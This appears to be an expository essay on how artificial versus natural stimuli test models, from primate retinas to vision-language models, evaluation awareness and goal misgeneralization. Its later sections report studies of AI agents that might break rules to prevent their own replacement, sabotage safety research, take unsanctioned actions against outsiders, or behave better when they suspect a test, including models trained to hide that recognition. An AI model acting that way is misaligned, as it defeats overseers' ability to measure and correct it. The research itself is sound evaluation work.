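In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) recorded from 172 cells in the retinas of marmosets, a small monkey. For each cell, they fitted one model to responses to random noise and another to responses to natural movies. Each model contains a spatial filter, which describes how light at each position affects the cell. They then transferred each filter to the other kind of stimulus and refitted the rest of the model. The table shows how much this lowered the correlation between predicted and actual responses, compared with fitting the whole model to the new stimulus.

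| Cell type | Loss on movies with a filter from noise | Loss on noise with a filter from movies |
|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| OFF parasol | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Large OFF | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| ON parasol | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For comparison, models fitted and tested on movies had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.83. The filters from noise transferred fairly well, which supports Rust and Movshon. But much of the response to a movie follows broad changes in brightness, which are easy to predict, so the correlation can drop only slightly even when a model makes larger errors about fine detail. The filters also differed. In those from movies, light surrounding the centre of a cell's area opposed the response more strongly in all four cell types, and the midget cells responded to a larger central area.

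Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt to the stimulus. If so, a filter measured with noise correctly describes a cell while it views noise, but is not a fixed property of the cell. They had no third stimulus on which to compare the filters, so part of the difference could arise because noise and movies differ in how precisely they let a filter be estimated.

### Supernormal stimuli

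An unnatural stimulus can also reveal a mechanism that operates in nature. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. He also described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than their own. Biologists call an object that produces a stronger response than the natural one a *supernormal stimulus*.

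Natural eggs might not be enough to show which rule a bird follows. Suppose that a species' eggs are all between 50 and 60 mm long, and that a bird could be choosing either the largest egg or the egg closest to 60 mm. Both rules lead to the same choice between any two natural eggs. Offering the bird a 60 mm egg and a 100 mm egg distinguishes the rules, although no bird of this species has ever laid a 100 mm egg.

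Confusion does not easily explain the response to a supernormal stimulus, because a confused animal would be more likely to ignore the object or respond erratically than to respond more strongly than usual. But a rod differs from a gull's head in colour, shape and contrast. Finding out which of these the chicks respond to requires models that vary one feature at a time, and Tinbergen made many of these too.

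### Neural networks as models of human vision

The dispute returned when neural networks became leading models of human vision. Researchers often judge these models by how well they predict people's errors or brain activity on large sets of photographs. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues object that such comparisons don't test which features produce the good predictions. On natural photographs of cats and elephants, for example, a network that used only texture would perfectly predict the answers of a person who used only shape. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to evaluate models against experiments that manipulate a variable to test a hypothesis. They argue that networks explain almost none of the results psychologists have obtained this way.

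The journal published many replies. In *Let's Move Forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues argue that a theory of vision needs to make predictions for any image, as networks do but verbal theories don't, and that a shared set of benchmarks can include results from controlled experiments. Golan, Taylor and colleagues reply that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses. A failure to reproduce a psychological finding counts against the network tested, but another with a different architecture or training may succeed. Both replies give good reasons not to abandon networks. But a benchmark of photographs alone still can't distinguish the texture network from the shape network, so the replies support adding controlled experiments.

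*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes a model of human vision that did well on a large database of natural images but got basic facts wrong about masking, the effect by which one pattern makes another harder to see. Simple artificial patterns revealed the error and suggested a correction. The corrected model still did well on the database, but so had the original, so the database alone gave little reason to prefer the corrected one.

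### Between natural and artificial

Some designs combine the control of artificial stimuli with more of the structure of natural ones. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* describes a program that measures statistics of a photographed texture, including how different edge-like features occur together, and then adjusts random noise until it has the same statistics. To make a control for this naturalistic image, the program matches only the simpler statistics, which describe the amount of contrast at each scale and orientation. According to *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, neurons in the primary visual cortex respond equally to both kinds of image on average, while neurons in the next area, V2, respond more strongly to the naturalistic kind. The simpler statistics can't explain this difference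 because they are the same in both images.

Generative models offer a similar compromise for sound. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* reports that artificial animal calls from such a model produced neural responses comparable to those from real calls. Models of neurons fitted to the artificial calls predicted responses as well as models fitted to real ones.

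Researchers can also leave the images alone and look for natural ones in which cues happen to conflict. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, did this with questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" They first found the five categories most strongly associated with each object, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(X, Y) = log[ P(X and Y) / (P(X) · P(Y)) ]

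Suppose forks appear in 4% of photographs and knives in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.2%. If they actually appear together in 2%, the ratio is 10 and the association is strong. The researchers then chose photographs that contained at least two of the categories associated with an object but not the object itself. The correct answer for these photographs is "no", even though the rest of the scene makes "yes" seem likely.

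Selecting photographs that already lack an expected object avoids traces of editing, but such photographs are rare. In test sets that asked about random objects, about 2% of the questions involved one. The search also turns up photographs in which the object is present but an annotator overlooked it. Mohammad and Younis estimate that about 10% of the labels were wrong in the conflict questions they drew from OpenImages, a large photo collection, compared with 5% in ordinary questions from the same collection. The selected photographs may also differ from others in more than the missing object. For instance, a table laid without forks may be in an unusual restaurant, and the model may respond to that.

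### From edited to unedited images

Mohammad and Younis also tested whether results from edited images carry over to unedited ones. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. To measure each model's reliance on a cue, they edited 100 labelled photographs from COCO, a standard image dataset. When the cue was written words, they pasted a label naming an absent object onto each photograph and asked whether that object was there. As a control, they pasted a label naming an object that was present. If a model wrongly answers "yes" 40% of the time with the misleading label and 5% with the control, its reliance is the difference, 0.35.

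The researchers compared these figures with the models' errors on photographs of objects with real handwritten stickers, such as one naming a different object. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between reliance and the rise in wrong "yes" answers was 0.76. Across nine models that the researchers had not used to design the method, and for which they had fixed their predictions in advance, the correlation was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1). Six of these nine models share an architecture, so the nine provide less independent evidence than unrelated models would.

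The match between the cues mattered. Reliance measured with pasted sentences that *denied* an object's presence had a correlation of −0.50 with the effect of the stickers. The answer format also mattered, since reliance measured with yes-or-no questions didn't predict which models relied on pasted words when naming objects freely (−0.02).

To measure reliance on the surrounding scene, Mohammad and Younis erased an object from an image, filled the gap, and asked models whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. Among the 18 models used to develop the method, this reliance had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the rate of wrong "yes" answers on unedited COCO photographs. Some models answer "yes" more readily to everything, but adjusting for this left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.77. On a different set of web images,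 the same adjustment lowered the correlation for nine new models from 0.80 to −0.03, though nine models are too few for a reliable adjustment.

Erasing an object can leave traces such as a shadow, and an object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 images. Without those images, average reliance fell from 0.274 to 0.228, but the ranking of the models hardly changed and the correlation on COCO rose to 0.89. On two models, placebo edits that filled in a patch of background had about a tenth of the effect of erasing the object.

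### Choosing a model in advance

A more demanding test was whether reliance could help someone choose a model for a new set of images without running any candidate on it. Mohammad and Younis predicted each model's error as

predicted error = source error + reliance × share of misleading questions

Source error is the model's error on ordinary questions about the original 100 or so photographs and their edited versions. Suppose model A has a source error of 5% and a reliance of 0.4, and model B has 10% and 0.1. If a tenth of the questions are misleading, the predicted errors are 9% for A and 11% for B. If 80% are misleading, the predicted errors are 37% for A and 18% for B, so B is the better choice.

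The researchers registered their predictions, then tested them on new images from three sources. A separate program, calibrated on labelled examples, estimated that 80% of the questions were misleading. The table shows the error of the model that each method chose from 21 candidates.

| Images | Chosen by source error alone | Chosen by source error and reliance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 31.5% | 19.9% |
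| Objects365 | 29.3% | 17.6% |
| COCO | 6.6% | 6.4% |

The method succeeded on the first two datasets but showed no improvement on COCO, which had supplied the edited images. It selected Qwen2.5-VL-7B every time, whereas selecting by source error alone gave InternVL3-14B. In a later analysis, Mohammad and Younis found that COCO's misleading questions were easy, with all 21 models answering about 70% of them correctly, compared with 31% for OpenImages. InternVL3-14B's error rate was 3 to 5 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's on the misleading questions, but 15 to 18 points lower on questions about objects that were present. Because 80% of the questions were misleading and 20% were about present objects, the higher error rate added 2.4 to 4 points to InternVL3-14B's overall error and the lower one removed 3 to 3.6, so the two models tied.

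The failure on COCO shows how a test can rank models correctly but give the wrong values. The formula predicted an average error of 35%, but the actual average was 8%. Suppose three models have true reliances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on natural images, and editing adds 0.2 to each. The measured values are then 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their rank correlation with the true values is 1, but the first is three times too large. A high correlation across models is therefore good evidence that an edited test captures a difference between models that also matters in unedited images, but much weaker evidence about how often any one model will fail.

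The correlation also doesn't establish why the models fail. A model that can't make out small objects might depend on the scene instead, and might misread an edited patch for the same reason. Scores on the two tests would then correlate even if the edit measured how well models see detail more than how much they rely on context. A researcher could test this by making the objects larger and clearer in both kinds of image and checking whether the models that relied most on context still do.

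## What happens when a language model notices that a scenario is artificial?

Traces of editing can shift an image classifier's score even if nothing in the network represents the image as edited. A language model may also represent its input as a test or simulation and answer accordingly. Suppose a researcher tests whether an AI agent will break rules to prevent its own replacement. The agent reads an email saying that a new model will take over tomorrow, and the next email contains the password it would need to stop this. The emails are fluent, so the model can process them easily, but real inboxes rarely contain such a coincidence. A model that has learned what tests look like may therefore behave as it would in a test.

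The placebos used for edited text don't control for the model noticing that a scenario is artificial. Paraphrasing the version without the threat matches the amount of rewording, but it doesn't make the scenario look any more like a test.

### Three kinds of awareness

A model has *evaluation awareness* when it recognizes that it is probably taking a test. This awareness is *prompted* if the model can identify a test when asked, and *spontaneous* if it raises the possibility without being asked, either in its answer or in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). A model has *simulation awareness* when it treats its surroundings, such as the websites it visits, as not real. Either kind can occur without the other, since a student in a written exam has only evaluation awareness and a pilot practising alone in a flight simulator has only simulation awareness.

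A model's awareness of being tested can change in opposite directions depending on whether it is measured by asking the model or by counting its spontaneous mentions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. When asked after an interaction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified a test 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Yet spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only those would have made the newer model seem worse at recognising tests. Asking is also an imperfect measure, because the question may give the model an idea that played no part in its earlier behaviour.

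### Comparing tests with real work

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute checked how realistic its own tests were. The tests examined whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The set-up imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with a second model playing the users and making up the results of the assistant's commands. For comparison, the researchers had records of institute staff using the real Claude Code.

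A transcript can look like a test because of its task or because of its environment, for example if a simulated user writes implausible messages. The sabotage scenarios differed from the real records in both. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues had a language model summarise the tasks in the real records, then ran those tasks in the simulated environment. If models could distinguish the resulting transcripts from the real ones, the environment was probably revealing the test.

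The researchers showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. On the ordinary tasks, two of the models did worse than guessing, and the third, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all three judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real work, often because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues conclude that they had mostly made the environment realistic, but not the task. The 62% may partly reflect differences between Opus and Sonnet, because Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real transcripts, while each model judged simulated transcripts of its own work.

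The institute may have to use suspicious tasks, because the opportunities for sabotage it wants to study are probably rare in current use. Souly and colleagues point out that the suspicion would matter less if the same tasks also occurred in deployment, where they would make the model equally suspicious.

In its sabotage study, the institute also counted how often models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 12.7% without a chain of thought and 17.1% with one, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures include passing remarks, after which the models often carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its chain of thought. The institute found no sabotage by any model, though a model might behave well because it recognises the test.

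### Why the two kinds of awareness can bias results in opposite directions

A later study from the institute, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), measured both evaluation and simulation awareness. It gave eight recent models 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a permitted target, and recorded whether the models took unsanctioned action against outsiders.

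In a majority of samples, most of the models considered whether internet services such as the code-sharing site GitHub were simulated. All but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and many transcripts contained both statements. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 2% of samples without being asked, but identified this purpose in 45% when asked.

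A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if real people could be harmed, so the test overestimates misconduct. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases. In the test, half of the runs arouse no suspicion and have the same rate of 10%. In a quarter, the model concludes that nobody real is involved and misbehaves 20% of the time. In the last quarter, it suspects an alignment test and never misbehaves. The measured rate is

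0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.25 × 0% = 10%

The measured rate is correct only because the two errors cancel. If a new version suspects an alignment test in half of the runs and suspects nothing in only a quarter, the measured rate falls to 7.5% even though the model's behavior in real cases hasn't changed. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's newer models came from better alignment, because these models took fewer unsanctioned actions than Mythos 5 but also suspected an alignment test much more often.

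### Crossing the cue with realism

A researcher can test whether a cue's effect depends on artificiality by varying the cue and the artificiality of the scenario independently. In the threatened-agent example, this requires four versions of the scenario, with a staged setting and one that resembles real work, each with and without the threat of replacement. The rates of rule-breaking in this table are invented.

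| Setting | No threat | Threat | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Realistic | 4% | 4% | 0 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects: (40 − 10) − (4 − 4) = 30 points. A researcher who used only staged scenarios would correctly report that the threat increased rule-breaking there, but would be wrong to expect the same in real work. Averaging the rows gives an effect of 15 points, which matches neither setting.

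With 100 independent runs of each version, the 95% margin of error would be about 12.5 points for the interaction and 5 points for the effect in the realistic setting. The researcher could conclude that the threat matters more in staged scenarios, but couldn't rule out an effect of a few points in realistic ones. The researcher would also need many different scenarios, since the result from a single scenario might depend on its details.

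Making a scenario realistic can be a fat-handed edit, one that changes more than intended. If the realistic version adds 50 ordinary emails, the model may overlook the one with the threat. Asking the model afterwards what will happen tomorrow can reveal whether it did. The threat can also change how realistic the scenario seems. Souly and colleagues found that the prospect of replacement generally made Opus 4.5 more suspicious. Researchers therefore have to check realism in all four versions, for example by having models compare each one with real transcripts.

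### Realistic to whom?

Researchers often ask people to judge realism instead. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had people rate 100 of the 904 scenarios in a test of model behaviour, with five raters per scenario. The average score for "overall realism" was 4.10 out of 5, but that average also includes ratings of how clear the scenario was, how important it was and how well it tested the intended behaviour. Plausibility and naturalness, the two ratings closest to realism, were lower, at 3.86 and 3.91. Without ratings of real conversations on the same scale, it is hard to say whether 3.9 is high.

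Human ratings also can't show what a model will recognise. A person may find it plausible that an employee would ask an AI system to change another system's values, while a model may recognise the request from published tests. The abstract of *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in open-weight models, awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. This agrees with the institute's result for sabotage tasks.

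### Telling the model what is real

A simpler experiment keeps the task fixed and changes how the prompt describes the situation. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. The first drop may therefore not show that models behave better in a test, because both statements may have drawn attention to the consequences of answering. Two other framings left compliance at 18.1%, so adding a framing doesn't always reduce it.

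Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model, but few effects were this large. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant change. In a separate experiment with one small model, hypothetical framing reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance hardly changed because most of the refusals were replaced by ambiguous answers.

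Nayan and colleagues also used a cue conflict to study how models recognise tests. Given one random conversation from a test and one from real use, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model rated the test conversation as more test-like 67.6% of the time. This figure fell to 50.8%, about the same as guessing, on prompts that varied format (like a benchmark or casual) independently of purpose (test or real use). Among prompts in benchmark format, the model correctly classified more than 90% of those from tests but almost none of those from real use, because it was recognising the format rather than the purpose. Realistic formatting might therefore prevent this model from identifying a test, but real users who write in the style of a benchmark would get its test behaviour, if it has any.

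### Does a stated suspicion explain the behaviour?

If a model writes "this may be a test" and then refuses a request, the suspicion may have caused the refusal, or the request may have been so blatantly dangerous that it caused both. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it.

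In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused in 34.7% of runs where it didn't mention a test and 79.8% of runs where it mentioned only a test of its safety. With each prompt weighted equally, the rates were 38.8% and 73.6%. The smaller gap suggests that part of the original difference came from which prompts made the model suspect a test.

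Compliance also varied with the kind of test the model suspected. In a comparison that weighted 52 prompts equally, the model complied 57% of the time when it suspected a test of its capabilities and 25% when it suspected a test of its safety. A single rate of evaluation awareness would combine these two cases. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, though, because even on the same prompt, earlier reasoning could lead to both the suspicion and the answer.

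To show that suspicion causes the behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion. Zhuang and Aranguri cut off chains of thought just before the sentence about a test and let the model continue. The model expressed the same kind of suspicion again in 66% of the continuations, so deleting the sentence usually didn't remove the suspicion. They also inserted sentences about testing into other chains of thought. This changed how often the model complied, but the paper contradicts itself about which sentences increased compliance.

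A model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program uses) more often in test-like settings. They regenerated parts of the chain of thought until no detected mention of a test remained. The difference in type-hint use between test-like and ordinary settings was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because these models were deliberately trained to behave differently, the experiment shows that silent recognition can affect behaviour, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

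Researchers have also looked in a model's internal values for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it studied, but such a classifier may detect differences in the prompts that the model doesn't treat as signs of a test. To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its chain of thought. Without special instructions, the sign appeared in 91% of answers to multiple-choice exam questions from one benchmark and in none of the answers to harmful requests from another. They then applied ten simple classifiers and two other kinds of method to the model's internal values from before the sign appeared, and none could reliably predict whether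 it would appear.

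## Does a strange answer reveal a preference or a loss of competence?

A language model that behaves differently because it recognises a test has at least understood its input. Other surprising answers may come from a model that has not. Suppose a classifier labels an image of a cat with elephant skin "elephant". It may have registered both cues and followed the texture, which would be a *revealed preference*, a consistent choice between cues or outcomes that the model can still recognise and act on. Or the image may be so unlike a photograph that the classifier can no longer process it properly, which would be a *competence breakdown*. ("Preference" describes a pattern of answers here and doesn't imply that the classifier wants anything.)

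A preference and a loss of competence should produce different patterns of answers. A preference should appear across many images and, if the model takes questions, across rewordings of the question. It should persist after small changes to the edit, such as using a different photograph of elephant skin. The model should still do well on other tasks with the same image, such as saying which way the animal is facing. If the model has lost competence, we would expect guesses, many answers that match neither cue, and different answers from models trained with different random seeds. Variation between seeds is the weakest of these signs, because two competent models can learn different rules from the same data.

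### Why preferences have to be consistent

Economists infer what people prefer from what they choose. But if someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, no ranking of the three drinks fits those choices, so no ranking can predict the next one. Economists therefore usually require preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Without a condition like this, saying that someone preferred an option would only restate that they chose it.

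Random choices can pass this test. Three options form three pairs, so there are eight patterns of choice, and six of them are transitive. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would look consistent 75% of the time. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 patterns are transitive, so the figure drops to 12%.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind with many more options. They used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, to teach 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. The agents saw only one object at a time during training, so their training didn't determine how they would choose between two. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They gave each agent 100 attempts per pair and recorded which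 object it reached first, or whether it reached neither.

Because the agents' choices varied between attempts, Brown and Young used a probabilistic version of transitivity. Each object gets a score, and

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

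This is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs don't always produce erratic behaviour. But the figure reflects only which object won each pair. If an agent reached one object 6 times, the other twice, and neither in 92 attempts, that pair would count as much as one split 75 to 25. Consistency also doesn't show that an agent recognises all of its options. An agent that couldn't see black objects would still have perfectly consistent scores, with black ranked last.

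### Correcting for guesses

When a model chooses from a list of answers, some guesses will match a cue by chance. Suppose a classifier has 16 possible answers and sees 100 images in which cues A and B conflict. Its answer matches A in 30 images, B in 20 and neither in 50.

Assume that in each image the classifier either follows one of the cues or guesses, with all 16 answers equally likely. A guess then matches neither cue with probability 14/16, so the number of guesses is about

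50 / (14/16) ≈ 57

About 3.6 of these guesses (57/16) match each cue by chance. Subtracting them leaves about 26 images in which the classifier really followed A (30 − 3.6) and about 16 in which it followed B (20 − 3.6).

| | Followed A | Followed B | Neither | A's share of the answers that follow a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Corrected for guesses | 26 | 16 | 57 | 62% |

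The corrected counts add up to 99 because of rounding. The correction barely changes A's share, but a ratio such as shape bias leaves out the images where the classifier showed no preference, which were the majority. A hundred images are also too few to be sure of much. The 95% range for the number of guesses is about 46 to 68, and a fair coin would split 50 answers at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about a fifth of the time.

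The calculation doesn't require uniform guesses if the set of images is balanced. If each category supplies cue A in a sixteenth of the images and cue B in another sixteenth, a confused classifier that always answers "clock" will match each cue in a sixteenth of the images, and the result will be the same. But if cue A is "cat" in every image and the confused classifier always answers "cat", every guess will look like a choice of A.

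The correction also requires answer options that match neither cue. If the only options are A and B, one matching each cue, a split of 60 to 40 could come from 60 real choices of A and 40 of B, or from 20 real choices of A and 80 guesses divided evenly between A and B.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Competence is often easier to recognise in an agent than in a classifier, because an agent has to do many things correctly to make progress. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it and continued to the end.

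They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. In slides about this work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. Langosco and colleagues measured how often by calculating how many coins an agent would collect if the coins were invisible. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin may have had a small influence. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at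 avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it.

Even when an agent is clearly competent, its goal can be ambiguous. A CoinRun agent's goal could have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the idea that its goal was to move right.

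In another experiment, they put two cues in conflict. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, and the strength of each cue depended on the particular shape or colour, so this result doesn't show that such agents generally prefer colour to shape.

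Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, checked explicitly for a loss of competence. In one of their games, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze during training. A low score when the cheese is elsewhere could mean that the mouse goes to the corner or that it wanders aimlessly. The researchers therefore made two further measurements:

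- They tested the agents on ordinary mazes, with the cheese in the corner, and the agents scored highly.
- In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, they scored the same agents on reaching the corner, although they had never used this score in training. The agents that did badly at finding the cheese did well on this score.

The second measurement is more informative because it tests competence on the altered mazes. With standard training, the mice kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

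Almost any behaviour can look like competent pursuit of an unintended goal if the researcher chooses that goal afterwards. For example, an agent stuck in a corner scores perfectly if its goal is taken to be staying there. To guard against this, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations for paths through a small grid: that the agent was heading for one of the squares, or that an undirected policy had produced the path. When they moved the goal and the policy went to the goal's old location, the goal-directed explanation had a probability of 99.99%. When they moved the starting point and the policy got stuck, it had a probability of 7%. They acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, where it is also hard to say in advance which goals are plausible.

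### When competence fails for only one cue

Running to the end of a level shows that an agent can run and jump, but not that it can recognise a coin halfway along. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained with the coin always in the same place might not recognise it elsewhere. Whether that would still be goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires that the agent do very badly at the goal it was trained for and be robustly capable at another. An agent that can't recognise the moved coin but runs expertly to the end could meet that definition.

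*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) sets a stricter condition, that the agent must have the abilities needed for the *intended* goal. An agent counts as having an ability if a little more training would bring it out. For example, if the agent learned to collect moved coins after a few hundred levels, it probably had the ability already, but probably not if it needed nearly as much training as a new agent. The paper contrasts an agent that competently follows a partner to the wrong places with one that gets stuck because its view is upside down.

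A model with a preference for texture and a model that can't recognize shapes in edited images will also give the same answer to a cue-conflict image. So will a model that outputs "elephant" for any image it can't identify. The following table shows how further tests could distinguish these models. The last test is possible only for models that accept questions.

| Test | Prefers texture but can read both cues | Can't read shape after editing | Says "elephant" when confused |
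|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's shape, elephant's skin | elephant | elephant | elephant |
| Elephant's shape, cat's fur | cat | cat | elephant |
| Cat's shape, plain grey surface | cat | guess | elephant |
| Cat's shape, elephant's skin: "Which animal has this outline?" | cat | guess | elephant |

The researcher should make the grey cat with the same software, to test whether the shape survives that kind of editing. Even then, the wrinkles in the elephant skin might hide an outline that is clear on a grey surface. Asking the model about the outline of the original hybrid avoids this problem. A correct answer shows that the model can recognize the shape, but not that it did so when it first answered "elephant".

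### Defaults that look like preferences

The model in the last column is a realistic possibility. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often converge towards a constant. This constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For example, if 60% of the training images show elephants and 40% show cats, the best prediction without seeing the image is a 60% probability of "elephant". A classifier that makes this prediction whenever it can't read an image will label every unreadable image "elephant".

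Such a default is consistent across images and changes to the edit, and may even be the same for every random seed, because it comes from the proportions in the training data. Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence against erratic guessing but not against a default. Better checks are to swap the cues, as in the second row of the table, or to show the model equally processed images with neither cue. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that other networks instead continue their last trend, so their outputs become more and more extreme, which arouses more suspicion than a plausible constant.

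Asking a language model the same question repeatedly has the same weakness, and some measures of consistency add another. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into a consistent part and a part that varies between samples, then calculates the share that varies. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that this share depends on whether the most common answer is correct. If a model gives the same answer to each question eight times out of nine, its inconsistency score is about 1, the maximum, when those answers are correct, but only 0.125 when they are wrong. Cue conflicts often have no correct answer, so it makes more sense to measure directly how often repeated answers agree.

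### Where the distinction becomes unclear

Some behaviour fits both a preference and a loss of competence. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, an agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the last chest, even though it didn't need them all. This looks like a preference for keys. But occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the screen displayed in a corner. That is still consistent with a preference for keys, but it is also a failure to interpret the display.

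An agent can choose a goal because it misjudges its own abilities. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and a gem is worth 4. The agent can always reach the gem and could reach the coin 90% of the time, but it estimates its chance of reaching the coin at 30%. It will choose the gem, because 0.3 × 10 = 3 is less than 4. A researcher who saw it move competently towards the gem might infer that it valued the gem more. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for this reason that correcting false beliefs about which targets are reachable reduces failures of both capability and goals. Placing the coin within easy reach would help to distinguish a preference for the gem from a mistaken estimate. If the agent still chose the gem, a mistaken estimate would be a less likely explanation.

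Different parts of one system can also suggest different goals. The CoinRun agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The reward estimates were highest at the wall, while the chosen actions kept moving the agent through it. "The agent prefers to move right" is true of its actions, but no single preference describes both components.

The distinction may not apply to a classifier that never learned to use shape. Such a classifier can only follow texture when texture and shape conflict, so by the definition above it has no preference between them. It hasn't lost competence either, because it treats the hybrid exactly as it treats a photograph.

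A language model's behaviour may be too irregular to call either a preference or a loss of competence. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, an online discussion, one of the researchers behind the 2022 paper recalls testing whether a model that summarised news articles had learned to value stating facts. If it had, it might invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but the researcher's overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", and the team left the example out of the paper. The published examples are therefore a selection of the clearest cases. They show that a model can competently pursue the wrong goal, but they don't show how often strange inputs lead to this rather than to confusion.
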